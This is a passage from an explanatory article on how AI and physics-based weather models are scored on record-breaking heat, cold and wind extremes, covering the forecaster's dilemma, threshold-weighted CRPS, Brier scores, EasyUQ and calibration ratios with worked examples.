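They calculated both for records broken by at least a given margin, and then raised the margin. The AI models' two-day forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin, and most of the error was bias. For GraphCast's heat forecasts, the pattern was similar in the tropics and at high latitudes, although different weather causes heat records in the two regions.

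By contrast, HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and it underpredicted heat and wind records only mildly. Over all cases, every model had a fairly small bias.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data for each place. If a forecast had a hard cap at an old record of 40 °C, it would be at least 1 K too low when the temperature reached 41 °C and at least 3 K too low at 43 °C. Each extra kelvin above the old record would add a kelvin of bias, so plotting the bias against the margin over the record would give a straight line.

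### Hits, misses and false alarms

The study also treats each forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the record will be broken. The simplest check is to count the predicted records. The AI models predicted fewer records than ERA5 contained, while HRES predicted about as many as HRES-fc0 contained, though it predicted slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

The study combines recall with precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, to check whether a model predicted the right records. Suppose a model forecasts 50 records, 30 of them occur, and 100 records occur in total. Its 20 false alarms lower its precision to 60%, and its 70 misses lower its recall to 30%.

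The next table gives Van Velthoven and colleagues' results for forecasts two days ahead. Here too, ERA5 is the reference for the AI models and HRES-fc0 is the reference for HRES. Each reference also determines which records occurred.

| Forecast | Heat precision | Heat recall | Wind precision | Wind recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 43.9% | 67.9% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| GraphCast | 74.3% | 34.0% | 61.6% | 21.9% |
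| Pangu-Weather | 68.0% | 37.2% | 49.9% | 21.5% |
| FuXi | 68.0% | 37.6% | 69.5% | 24.4% |

HRES caught far more of the heat records than GraphCast but also gave more false alarms. About three-quarters of GraphCast's heat-record forecasts were correct, but it missed two-thirds of the records that occurred. These figures alone do not show which model better distinguishes record days from other days, because a model that forecasts few records could catch more of them with a lower forecast threshold.

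Zhang and colleagues deal with this by shifting every forecast:

shifted forecast = forecast + gain × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's own forecasts for that place, month and lead time. Suppose the record is 38 °C, the forecast is 36.5 °C and *s* is 3 K. The model predicts no record at a gain of zero, but a gain of 0.6 raises the forecast to 38.3 °C, which counts as predicting one. Raising the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 traces a curve of precision against recall, and the model with the higher curve has fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught.

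HRES had a higher curve than each of the three AI models for heat, cold and wind at every lead time examined. Lam and colleagues had found that GraphCast did better than HRES on more moderate extremes.

The last measure is a correlation. The researchers code each case as 1 if the forecast exceeds the record and 0 if it does not, do the same for the reference data, and correlate the two series. HRES again came out ahead. They present this as a complement to precision and recall because it includes the cases in which nothing happened. For events this rare, though, the correlation is almost exactly

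√(precision × recall)

so it adds little new information. For the heat records in the table, it gives about 0.55 for HRES and 0.50 for each AI model.

The AI models' predictions also correlated with one another, so the models tended to make errors on the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the same biases from the same training data. But the models also start from the same ERA5 states, and some records are harder to predict than others, so the models would probably share errors even without shared biases.

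### Why a perfect forecast looks too low

The main objection to the record errors is mathematical, and Van Velthoven and colleagues give a proof. Let *Y* be the temperature that occurs and μ its conditional mean. A forecaster who always issues μ has an average error of zero over all possible outcomes.

Now keep only the outcomes above a threshold *u*, which have probability *p*. The conditional mean is a weighted average of the outcomes above and below the threshold:

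μ = *p* × (mean above *u*) + (1 − *p*) × (mean below *u*)

Subtracting the mean above *u* from both sides gives the average error on the cases that remain:

μ − (mean above *u*) = −(1 − *p*) × (mean above *u* − mean below *u*)

The right side is negative whenever outcomes on both sides of the threshold are possible. The forecast is therefore too low on average for the selected cases, although nothing is wrong with it. Raising the threshold removes the lowest remaining outcomes, so the mean of the rest cannot fall. Since μ stays the same, the apparent underprediction cannot shrink.

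Suppose the possible temperatures for a certain afternoon follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The ideal forecast is 38 °C.

| Outcomes included | Share of cases | Average outcome | Average error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 K |
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 K |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 K |
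| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | −6.6 K |

If the old record is 40 °C, the last three rows show records broken by at least 0, 2 and 4 K. The bias grows almost linearly with the margin, as it did for the AI models, but this forecast has no cap and would be 45 °C on a day when the conditional mean was 45 °C.

The selection also rewards a bad forecaster. A rival who always adds 3 K, and so forecasts 41 °C, gets these errors:

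| Forecast | RMSE, all outcomes | RMSE, outcomes above 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecast, 38 °C | 2.0 K | 3.2 K |
| Rival's forecast, 41 °C | 3.6 K | 0.9 K |

The rival is much worse overall and looks more than three times as accurate on the hot days.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) pointed out that if people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, they compared a perfect forecast with an "extremist" one that added 2.5 standard deviations every time. The extremist forecast had about ten times the mean squared error over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but a smaller error on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

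Grouping the cases by forecast avoids the problem. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. Every item that sold no units on a given day was over-forecast, because any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero, so these errors don't measure the quality of the forecasts. But if the tester groups all the items with a forecast of ten sales, their actual sales should average ten. In the same way, all the days with a forecast of 38 °C should average 38 °C, even if individual days were hotter or cooler.

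### How large the effect is in weather forecasts

The proof shows that selection causes some underprediction, but not how much. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma weakens when outcomes are highly predictable. In their simulation, the extremist won when two-thirds of the variance was unpredictable and lost when forecasts were much more precise.

Their setup, in which everything follows a normal distribution, also gives a rough size for the effect. When the outcome is *y*, the ideal forecast is on average too low by

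(unpredictable share of the variance) × (*y* − long-term average)

Suppose temperatures in a certain place and month vary with a standard deviation of 4 K, and two-day forecasts have an RMSE of 1 K, about the all-case value in the first table. The unpredictable share is 1²/4², or about 6%. A record 12 K above the monthly average would be underpredicted by 0.75 K, and each extra kelvin of margin would add only 0.06 K to that error. If the RMSE rises to 3 K at a longer lead time, the share rises to 56%, the same record would be underpredicted by almost 7 K, and each extra kelvin would add 0.56 K.

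Selection is therefore a strong explanation for underprediction at long lead times and a weaker one at two days, yet HRES had its largest advantage at short range. A hard cap adds 1 K of bias for each kelvin of margin, whereas selection alone should add a fraction of a kelvin roughly equal to the unpredictable share. Researchers could test for a cap by estimating that share for each place and lead time and comparing it with the measured slope of the bias. This would be a much stronger test than showing that the bias grows linearly with the margin.

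The estimate of 0.75 K is probably too low for real records, because many of them occur in unusual situations where forecasts are less certain than on an average day. Errors in the reference data also matter, because a case is more likely to count as a record if ERA5 is too warm. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that real curves combine many places and weather situations, so they may not follow the pattern for a single forecast.

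Selection also affects HRES, but the design of the main test reduces the effect. The test selects records from ERA5 and scores the AI models against the same high values that qualified each case as a record, but it scores HRES against a different dataset. That may explain the otherwise odd result in the first table, where HRES has a smaller error on heat records than on all cases. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected the heat records from HRES-fc0 instead, the HRES error relative to HRES-fc0 rose from 0.87 K to 1.16 K, which was still below GraphCast's 1.42 K.

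### A single run against an average

The second objection is that HRES is a single run while the AI models forecast an average, as described earlier. Wessel and colleagues support it with forecasts from 2022. In more than 80% of cases where a heat record was broken, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of the IFS ensemble, and its RMSE on records was much lower. Both forecasts come from the European Centre's physics-based system, so Wessel and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of forecast rather than to a better model.

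Part of this argument is convincing. The AI models predict too few records because an average contains too few extremes. In the example above, the ideal forecast of 38 °C never predicts a day above 40 °C, although 16% of days are that hot. A single run drawn at random from the same distribution would predict such a day 16% of the time.

However, the random run would not have smaller errors on the hot days. Its value does not depend on which outcome later occurs, so on days above 40 °C it would still average 38 °C, which is 3.1 K too low. Its RMSE on those days would be 3.8 K, compared with 3.2 K for the ideal forecast, because its own random variation adds to the error. If HRES were just another member of the ensemble, it would be above the ensemble average about half the time, not 80%. Something else must have made it warmer on those days, possibly the ensemble's coarser grid in 2022 or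 the reference, HRES-fc0, which comes from HRES itself.

The type of forecast matters more if the AI model has no better information than HRES. Suppose that both have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, but the AI model shrinks every departure from normal to 60% of its size, as in the earlier example. When the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal, HRES forecasts 1.8 on average and the AI model only 1.08. HRES looks far better on records, although both forecasts contain the same information and the AI model has the lower error overall.

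This effect also depends on predictability. The two-day figures used earlier give a correlation of about 0.97, so the best shrinkage is only about 3%, or roughly 0.4 K for a record 12 K above average. Local wind is harder to predict, and retraining by Subich and colleagues suggested that smoothing matters more for wind peaks than for heat. The mismatch is therefore a better explanation for the wind results, and for temperature errors at long lead times, than for temperature errors one or two days ahead.

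### How well the defences hold

Zhang and colleagues discuss the forecaster's dilemma themselves and say the record RMSE should not be the only criterion. They offer three checks.

They first point to the errors over all cases, which are of similar size for all the models. A forecaster who added 3 K every day would stand out immediately. HRES does not, so it cannot be winning through crude exaggeration. The comparison is, if anything, hard on HRES, since *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) argues that squared error may favour AI models because their training minimises a loss of that kind. (The abbreviations in the title stand for AI and numerical weather prediction.)

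But the check would miss a milder exaggeration. If the rival in the example added only 0.5 K, the RMSE would rise by 3% over all cases and fall by 15% on outcomes above 40 °C. If a model exaggerated only on hot days, its overall RMSE would rise even less, because those days are a small part of the average. The record counts are a better guide. In the rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES predicted about a third more heat records two days ahead than HRES-fc0 contained, but slightly too few cold and wind records. Some of its advantage on heat may therefore come from forecasting records too readily, but this can't explain its results for cold and wind.

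The precision–recall curves are a stronger defence because they count false alarms. Adding the same amount to every forecast in a given place and month only moves a model along its curve, so the rival who adds 3 K does not get a higher curve. Such a shift also offsets much of the muting in an averaged forecast. If uncertainty were the same every day, an ideal averaged forecast would rank days by their chance of a record better than a random single run, and its curve would be higher. The difference between averaged forecasts and single runs therefore does not easily explain why the HRES curve was higher. It could still contribute, because uncertainty does vary, and a day with a lower average but a wider range of outcomes can have a greater chance of a record.

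The curves have a different problem, which is that the models are scored on different events. Precision depends on how common the events are, and HRES-fc0 has about six times as many wind records as ERA5 in 2020 (338,235 against 53,345) and three times as many cold records. Suppose two models each catch half of the wind records and give 100 false alarms per 100,000 cases. Precision would be 13% with about 30 records per 100,000 cases, as in ERA5, and 49% with about 190, as in HRES-fc0. The curves in the main comparison therefore favour HRES for wind and cold. The comparison is fairer for heat, because the two datasets have similar numbers of heat records. Zhang and colleagues also drew curves for the operational AI models, using HRES-fc0 as the reference for every model, which avoids the problem.

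Their third check used all the cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller errors. Selecting cases by forecast completely removes the selection by outcome. It should even put a single run like HRES at a disadvantage, because a run with random variation is more likely to predict a record when that variation pushes it upwards, so its predicted records should be too extreme on average. GraphCast also had the advantage of having trained on the test year.

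The third check compares the models only when both predict a record, so it leaves out missed records, which are the main complaint about the AI models. The sample is also much smaller. In the rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues, which used the standard version of GraphCast, both models predicted a heat record in only 1,716 cases, while ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records. In those cases, HRES had a smaller error than GraphCast relative to HRES-fc0 (0.90 K against 1.09 K), but GraphCast had the smaller error relative to ERA5. For wind, the two models' errors were almost equal relative to HRES-fc0, and GraphCast's was smaller relative to ERA5. The third check therefore deals with the dilemma, but the ranking still depends on the reference data.

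Zhang has since worked with critics of the method on a joint test. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The test compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another AI model, on records from 2022. All four models started from the same analyses, which also served as the reference.

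When the researchers scored only the records that occurred, HRES scored best, as it had in April. They then adjusted each model's forecasts statistically and scored them on all cases, to measure how much information the forecasts contained rather than how extreme they were. HRES was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models' errors came mostly from missed records, while those of HRES came mostly from false alarms. According to the analysis, the rankings differed mainly because of miscalibration (forecast values that were systematically too high or too low), and much less because some models were better at telling record days from other days.

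## Scores that count both missed extremes and false alarms

If testers score only the cases where a record was broken, they miss false alarms, and exaggerated forecasts score better. They can fix this by scoring every case, including days when no record was broken, but counting only the part of each forecast that concerns values beyond the record. This works best with probability forecasts, for which the simplest score is the Brier score.

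### The Brier score

Take a yes-or-no event, such as a heat record at one place on one July day. If the forecast probability is *p*, and *o* is 1 when the record falls and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is

BS = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast that a record will be broken scores 0.49 if it is broken and 0.09 if it isn't, so misses and false alarms both worsen the score.

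The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If that probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The table compares three forecasts of a record with a true chance of 5%.

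| Forecast probability | Expected score, all days | Score on record days only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast scores better than the alarmist one over all days, but far worse on record days alone. It beats a constant forecast of "never" by only 0.0025. For rare events, even a proper score differs very little between a careful forecast and a lazy one.

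### Adding the size of the event

The Brier score for breaking a record is the same whether the record falls by 0.1 K or by 5 K. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) includes the size by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*, over all *z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, *y* is the value that occurred, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if *y* is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the variable, such as kelvins. For a forecast that gives a single value, it equals the absolute error.

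The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but starts at a threshold *u*:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*, from *u* to ∞

For cold records, the integral runs from −∞ to *u*. Van Velthoven and colleagues set *u* at the old record for each place and month, and then at values increasingly far beyond it.

This score is still proper. If *G* describes the true probabilities, the Brier formula above gives an expected score of

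∫ [*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)]² d*z* + ∫ *G*(*z*)[1 − *G*(*z*)] d*z*, both from *u* to ∞

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *F* matches *G* everywhere beyond the threshold. This argument requires *u* to be fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Lerch and colleagues show that if a tester instead multiplies a proper score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome, and the true density is *g*(*y*), the best forecast has a density proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). Keeping only the days above the record sets *w* to zero everywhere else, so the best forecast gives a record a 100% chance, even if its true chance is 5%.

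In their simulation, the "extremist" forecaster had a better (lower) CRPS than the perfect forecast on the highest 5% of outcomes (0.79 against 0.96). When they scored all the outcomes with the threshold-weighted CRPS at the same cut-off, the perfect forecast did better (0.018 against 0.575).

### A worked example

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a temperature forecast that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The old record is 40 °C, so the forecast gives an 84% chance of breaking it.

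If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score has two parts:

∫ *F*(*z*)² d*z* from 40 to 43, plus ∫ [1 − *F*(*z*)]² d*z* from 43 to ∞ ≈ 1.45 K

Nearly all of this comes from the first part, because the forecast gave too much probability to values below 43 °C. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the score is

∫ [1 − *F*(*z*)]² d*z* from 40 to ∞ ≈ 0.60 K

which is the cost of the false alarm. The next table adds a more cautious forecast with a mean of 39 °C and the same standard deviation, which gives a 16% chance of a record.

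| Temperature that occurs | Forecast centred on 41 °C | Forecast centred on 39 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 1.45 K | 2.84 K |
| 41 °C | 0.23 K | 0.86 K |
| 38 °C | 0.60 K | 0.01 K |

Neither forecast scores better on every outcome. If 43 °C and 38 °C were the only possible outcomes, the hotter forecast would have the better average score whenever 43 °C occurred more than about 30% of the time. Any outcome at or below 40 °C gives a forecast the same score as 38 °C would, whether the day just misses the record or is much colder.

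For an ensemble, the calculation is simpler than the integral suggests. The tester raises every value below the record to the record itself, for the members and the outcome alike, and then calculates

average distance from the members to the outcome − half the average distance between pairs of members

Suppose four members forecast 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C, and 43 °C occurs. If the record is 40 °C, values below it are raised to 40 °C, so the members become 40, 40, 41 and 42 °C. Their average distance from the outcome is 2.25 K, and the average distance between pairs is 1.17 K. The score is the first distance minus half the second, or 2.25 − 0.58 = 1.67 K. If 38 °C occurs instead, the outcome is also raised to 40 °C, and the score falls to 0.17 K.

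Scores for small ensembles need a correction because their probabilities are noisier. If the true chance is 20%, this noise adds 0.005 to the average Brier score of a 32-member ensemble and 0.0025 to that of a 64-member one. The October 2026 studies by Van Velthoven and colleagues and by Wessel and colleagues both use "fair" versions of the scores, which remove this added error. The formula above for pairs of members is already the fair version.

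### Four AI ensembles beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had 64 members each, GenCast-mini had 32 and the IFS ensemble had 50. They report each result as a skill score:

skill = 100% × (1 − average score of the AI ensemble / average score of the IFS ensemble)

The table shows skill on the threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the reference. A skill of 20% means that the AI ensemble's average score was 20% lower than the IFS ensemble's, and negative skill means that the IFS ensemble did better. Depth 2 means two local standard deviations beyond the old record. The averages at every threshold include all cases, whether or not a record occurred.

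| Extreme and AI ensemble | Record, 48 h | Record, 240 h | Depth 2, 48 h | Depth 2, 240 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, range of all four | 18.0 to 34.4% | 1.9 to 10.1% | 55.1 to 61.7% | 26.0 to 45.8% |
| Cold, range of all four | 33.7 to 40.6% | 8.9 to 16.8% | 20.0 to 41.5% | −3.6% for U-Cast, positive for the others |
| Wind, ArchesWeatherGen | 18.9% | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Wind, U-Cast | 16.1% | Positive | Positive | −4.6% |
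| Wind, WeatherNext 2 | 15.7% | Positive | Positive | −4.8% |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29.1% | Negative | −36.5% | Negative |

All four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble at every lead time tested in forecasting record heat and cold, meaning temperatures more extreme than any in their ERA5 training data for the same place, month and hours. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models in general cap their forecasts near the local record.

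The larger heat advantage at depth 2 needs more careful interpretation. Moving the threshold outwards lowers every system's score because less of each forecast counts, so only the ratio between two systems' scores is meaningful. That ratio can improve because the AI ensemble gets better or because the ensemble it is compared with gets worse, and here the IFS ensemble forecast deep heat records far too often. The sample also contains only 28 such heat records. For cold, the advantage shrank at depth 2 for three of the four AI ensembles. ArchesWeatherGen's two-day skill fell from 40.6% at the record to 20.0% at depth 2, while that of WeatherNext 2, the exception, rose from 33.7% to 41.5%.

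A fixed baseline such as the local climate normally helps to separate the two explanations, but it doesn't work for records. A forecast made from historical values gives zero probability to anything above the highest of them, so it misses every record.

The AI ensembles' results differed on wind, where GenCast-mini did worse than the IFS ensemble at every lead time and depth, on both the threshold-weighted CRPS and the Brier score. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against applying GenCast-mini's results to the full GenCast model, which has a finer grid and a larger internal mesh. The poor wind scores still show that producing an ensemble isn't enough to make an AI model good at forecasting records, since GenCast-mini did well on temperature with the same method.

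ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast showed the opposite pattern. In two-day wind forecasts, their ordinary CRPS was 19.5% and 18.6% worse than the IFS ensemble's, but their scores for winds beyond the record were 18.9% and 16.1% better.

The two tail scores can also give different results. For wind at depth 2, ten days ahead, U-Cast was 4.6% worse than the IFS ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS but 2.6% better on the Brier score. WeatherNext 2 was 4.8% worse on the first and 20.8% worse on the second. The Brier score covers only whether the wind passes the threshold, so a model's results on the two scores can differ if it predicts the chance of an event better than its severity, or the reverse.

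### A statistically corrected physics ensemble

Most weather services use past forecasts to correct the known faults of a raw ensemble before they issue their final forecast, so a raw IFS ensemble may be too weak an opponent. Wessel and colleagues therefore included a corrected version in their comparison of heat forecasts for 2022. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the members with a normal distribution:

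mean = *a* + *b* × ensemble mean + seasonal adjustment

variance = *c* + *d* × ensemble variance

They estimated the numbers in these formulas separately for each cell and lead time from IFS forecasts for 2018 and 2019. If forecasts of about 36 °C had usually been 1 K too cool in those years, EMOS would centre the new forecast near 37 °C. If the members had usually been too close together, it would widen the distribution.

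The AI models were WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. The table shows their skill three days ahead relative to the raw IFS ensemble. Forecasts were verified against HRES-fc0, and results against ERA5 are less one-sided.

| Forecast | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, above the 90th percentile | Brier score, heat records |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 23% | 24% |
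| WeatherGen | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 14% | 11% | 14% |

The AI advantage did not shrink as events became more extreme, and for WeatherGen it grew. Across the thresholds, skill on the threshold-weighted CRPS stayed at 22–24% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–12% for the corrected ensemble, while WeatherGen's rose from 16% to 20%.

WeatherNext 2's Brier score on records was 24% lower than the raw IFS ensemble's. A simple correction, EMOS, lowered the ensemble's own score by 14%, closing more than half of the gap. Compared with the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2 was about 12% better and WeatherGen about 8% better. Part of the raw ensemble's deficit therefore comes from faults that a weather service would routinely remove. Wessel and colleagues describe EMOS as only a proxy for what the services do, and a more elaborate correction might close more of the gap.

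The 90% uncertainty intervals for the three record scores are narrow: 23–26%, 20–22% and 13–15%. Wessel and colleagues calculated them by resampling five-day blocks of 2022, so they reflect chance within that year but not differences between years. The AI ensembles also significantly beat the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, but these tests overlap heavily because they all use the same year of weather.

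The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill was 31–32% over Asia, but on heat records in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, it was 9–12%, and WeatherGen's was 1–2%. The AI advantage also shrank with lead time. For the hottest 1% of temperatures, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Neither study settles how to score GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, which each give one value. A tester can calculate a threshold-weighted CRPS for a single value, but the comparison would still penalise a smoothed forecast for being muted. In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues instead turned every model's output into a probability forecast by the same procedure and then scored the probabilities.

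The procedure, EasyUQ, assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of passing any given temperature. Under that assumption, it finds the probabilities with the best average CRPS. Suppose a model makes six forecasts for one place.

| Forecast | 34 °C | 35 °C | 36 °C | 37 °C | 38 °C | 39 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a record follow? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted probability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

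The outcomes at 36 and 37 °C are in the wrong order, so the procedure averages them. Repeating this for every other threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast. The CRPS of these distributions is the model's "potential CRPS". For extremes, Biegert and colleagues use its threshold-weighted version. Because monthly records differ, they first subtract the relevant record from each forecast and outcome.

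A second model with values exactly 3 K lower on the same six days would get the same fitted probabilities and the same score. The procedure removes any constant bias, so a model that never predicts a record can still do well if its highest forecasts are for the days when records occur. The potential CRPS measures how much information a forecast contains rather than how close its values are to the observations.

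Biegert and colleagues scored about 20 million forecasts per model for each variable and lead time, covering land and sea in 2020. On monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, every type of record and every lead time from one to ten days. The details differ by variable:

- **Temperature:** GraphCast and FuXi generally did best on heat and cold records. Every model lost skill relative to the local climate as the heat threshold rose towards the all-time record.
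- **Wind:** Pangu-Weather was competitive on monthly records and had the best scores on all-time records from three days onwards.
- **Sea-level pressure:** the models kept more of their skill at extreme thresholds than for any other variable. Pangu-Weather did well on record lows, with the best scores on all-time lows at seven and ten days.
- **Rain:** GraphCast had the best scores on monthly records at all lead times, and its lead over HRES was largest at short range. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain.

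Zhang and colleagues had found HRES ahead when comparing largely the same models over the same year. The two studies' main comparisons also use different reference data, but Biegert and colleagues consider the type of score a likely explanation for the different results. The AI forecasts could rank the dangerous days well while giving values that were too low.

The case for the AI models depends on adding up many local differences, most of them too small to be sure of individually. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28.2% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. But in about 97% of combinations, no single model was significantly better than all the others. Every available AI model significantly beat HRES in 3.4% of combinations.

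### The fit uses the test data

EasyUQ derives its probabilities from the same 2020 outcomes used to score them. In the six-forecast example, it gives a 100% chance of a record at 38 °C based on two cases, and the score treats that certainty as correct. Every model gets this advantage, so the comparison may still be fair, but the scores show the best anyone could have done with hindsight.

As a check, Biegert and colleagues fitted the procedure to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, which they could do only for Pangu-Weather and HRES. For values beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles, the ranking mostly stayed the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. But the scores worsened by more than the difference between the two models, and for pressure one day ahead they were about six times as high.

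The check can't work for records because the fitted distributions contain only values from the fitting period, which is part of the archive that defines the records. They therefore give a new record zero probability, whatever the model forecasts. If the temperature passes the record by 2 K, Pangu-Weather and HRES both score 2 K, and if it doesn't pass the record, both score zero. The record results show that the AI forecasts contained useful information in 2020, but a forecaster would need another method to turn that information into probabilities of future records.

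Biegert and colleagues also compared GraphCast's potential score with the actual score of GenCast, a related ensemble model, and found a strong correlation across places and lead times. This gives some support for using the potential score as a stand-in for an ensemble's score, but much of the correlation probably arises because some places and lead times are harder for any model to forecast.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes fairly when scoring single-value forecasts, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) set out to provide one. A consistent score is the single-value counterpart of a proper score, in that forecasters do best by reporting the quantity asked for, such as the mean. In the joint test with Zhang on 2022 records, HRES came last at longer lead times on a threshold-weighted squared error of this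 kind. Biegert and colleagues point out that such a score still favours models trained to predict the mean, so it doesn't remove the original difficulty.

### What tail scores can't measure

Restricting a score to the tail also discards evidence. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast had an ordinary CRPS of 0.46, and a forecaster who always gave the long-term distribution had 0.57. On the threshold-weighted CRPS for the top 5%, they scored almost the same, 0.018 and 0.019. In their experiments, significance tests based on tail scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

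*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends tail scores as useful when only one range of outcomes matters, because a forecast can be good in that range and poor elsewhere. The wind forecasts from ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast are a real example.

The choice of threshold can also change which model scores best. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulated several imperfect forecasters and found that their ranking could change as the threshold rose, so a developer could pick a threshold that favors their own model. The perfect forecaster always has the best expected score, but no real model is perfect. They also show that a forecaster that understates extremes and one that overstates them can get the same average CRPS, so the score alone doesn't show which way a model errs.

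In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no proper score can reliably detect errors in certain features of a distribution's far tail, such as the highest possible value.

Suppose that the true distribution *G* for a town has an upper limit of 45 °C, while another distribution *F* reaches 55 °C. A forecaster mixes the two, giving *F* a small share *s*. The mixture's upper limit is 55 °C however small *s* is, so it is always 10 K too high. But the mixture's expected CRPS is worse than that of the true distribution by only

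*s*² × ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)]² d*z*

If the integral is 5 K and *s* is 0.001, the penalty is 0.000005 K, which no realistic test could detect. A smaller share reduces the penalty further, and the threshold-weighted CRPS behaves the same way. Brehmer and Strokorb show that every proper score has this weakness. The weakness also affects statistical measures of how quickly probability falls as extremes get larger.

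Asking forecasters for the upper limit directly doesn't help, because no score always makes the correct limit the single best answer. Suppose one did. Then 45 °C would have the better expected score when the true distribution contains none of *F*, and 55 °C would when it is entirely *F*. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the share of *F*, so the two answers would tie at some share in between. But 55 °C is the only correct limit for any mixture that includes *F*, so it would also have to score better at that share, which is a contradiction.

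The proof doesn't rule out testing the chance of passing a fixed temperature. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the temperature with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being passed, are also easier to score than a limit. Given enough cases, a test can therefore compare models at the record and at several depths beyond it. But good results at depth 2 don't establish that a model's probabilities are realistic at depth 4. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that, for AI models that predict from tables of data, a small difference in score need not mean similar tails.

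## Checking whether forecast probabilities of extremes can be trusted

A tail score shows which of two systems did better, but people who act on a warning also need to know whether its probability is right. If a weather service gives a 20% chance of record heat on 100 occasions, records should fall on about 20 of them. Forecasts are calibrated if they pass this test at every probability. A system can get the better tail score without being calibrated, because the other system's probabilities may be even worse.

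### Counting forecast and observed records

The simplest check adds up all the forecast probabilities and compares the total with the number of records:

occurrence ratio = sum of forecast probabilities / number of records that occurred

If a system gives a 10% chance of a record on each of 200 days, and no chance on other days, the expected number of records is 20. If 25 occur, the ratio of expected to actual records is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the system forecast too few records, and a ratio above 1 means it forecast too many.

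Van Velthoven and colleagues define the ratio this way, while Wessel and colleagues divide the observed number by the forecast one. The table shows Wessel and colleagues' three-day results for heat in 2022, converted to the first definition.

| Forecast | Ratio for records, as published | Ratio for records, converted | Ratio above the 90th percentile, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
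| Corrected IFS ensemble | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | Close to 1 |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 1.04–1.06 | 1.04–1.06 |

The raw IFS ensemble predicted about a third too few heat records. The statistical correction produced 39% too many, probably because its normal distribution gives too much probability to very high temperatures. Both AI ensembles were within about 6% of the right number.

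The ratios were much worse for deeper records. For heat at least two local standard deviations past the old record, two days ahead, Van Velthoven and colleagues found these ratios:

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 8.31 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 |
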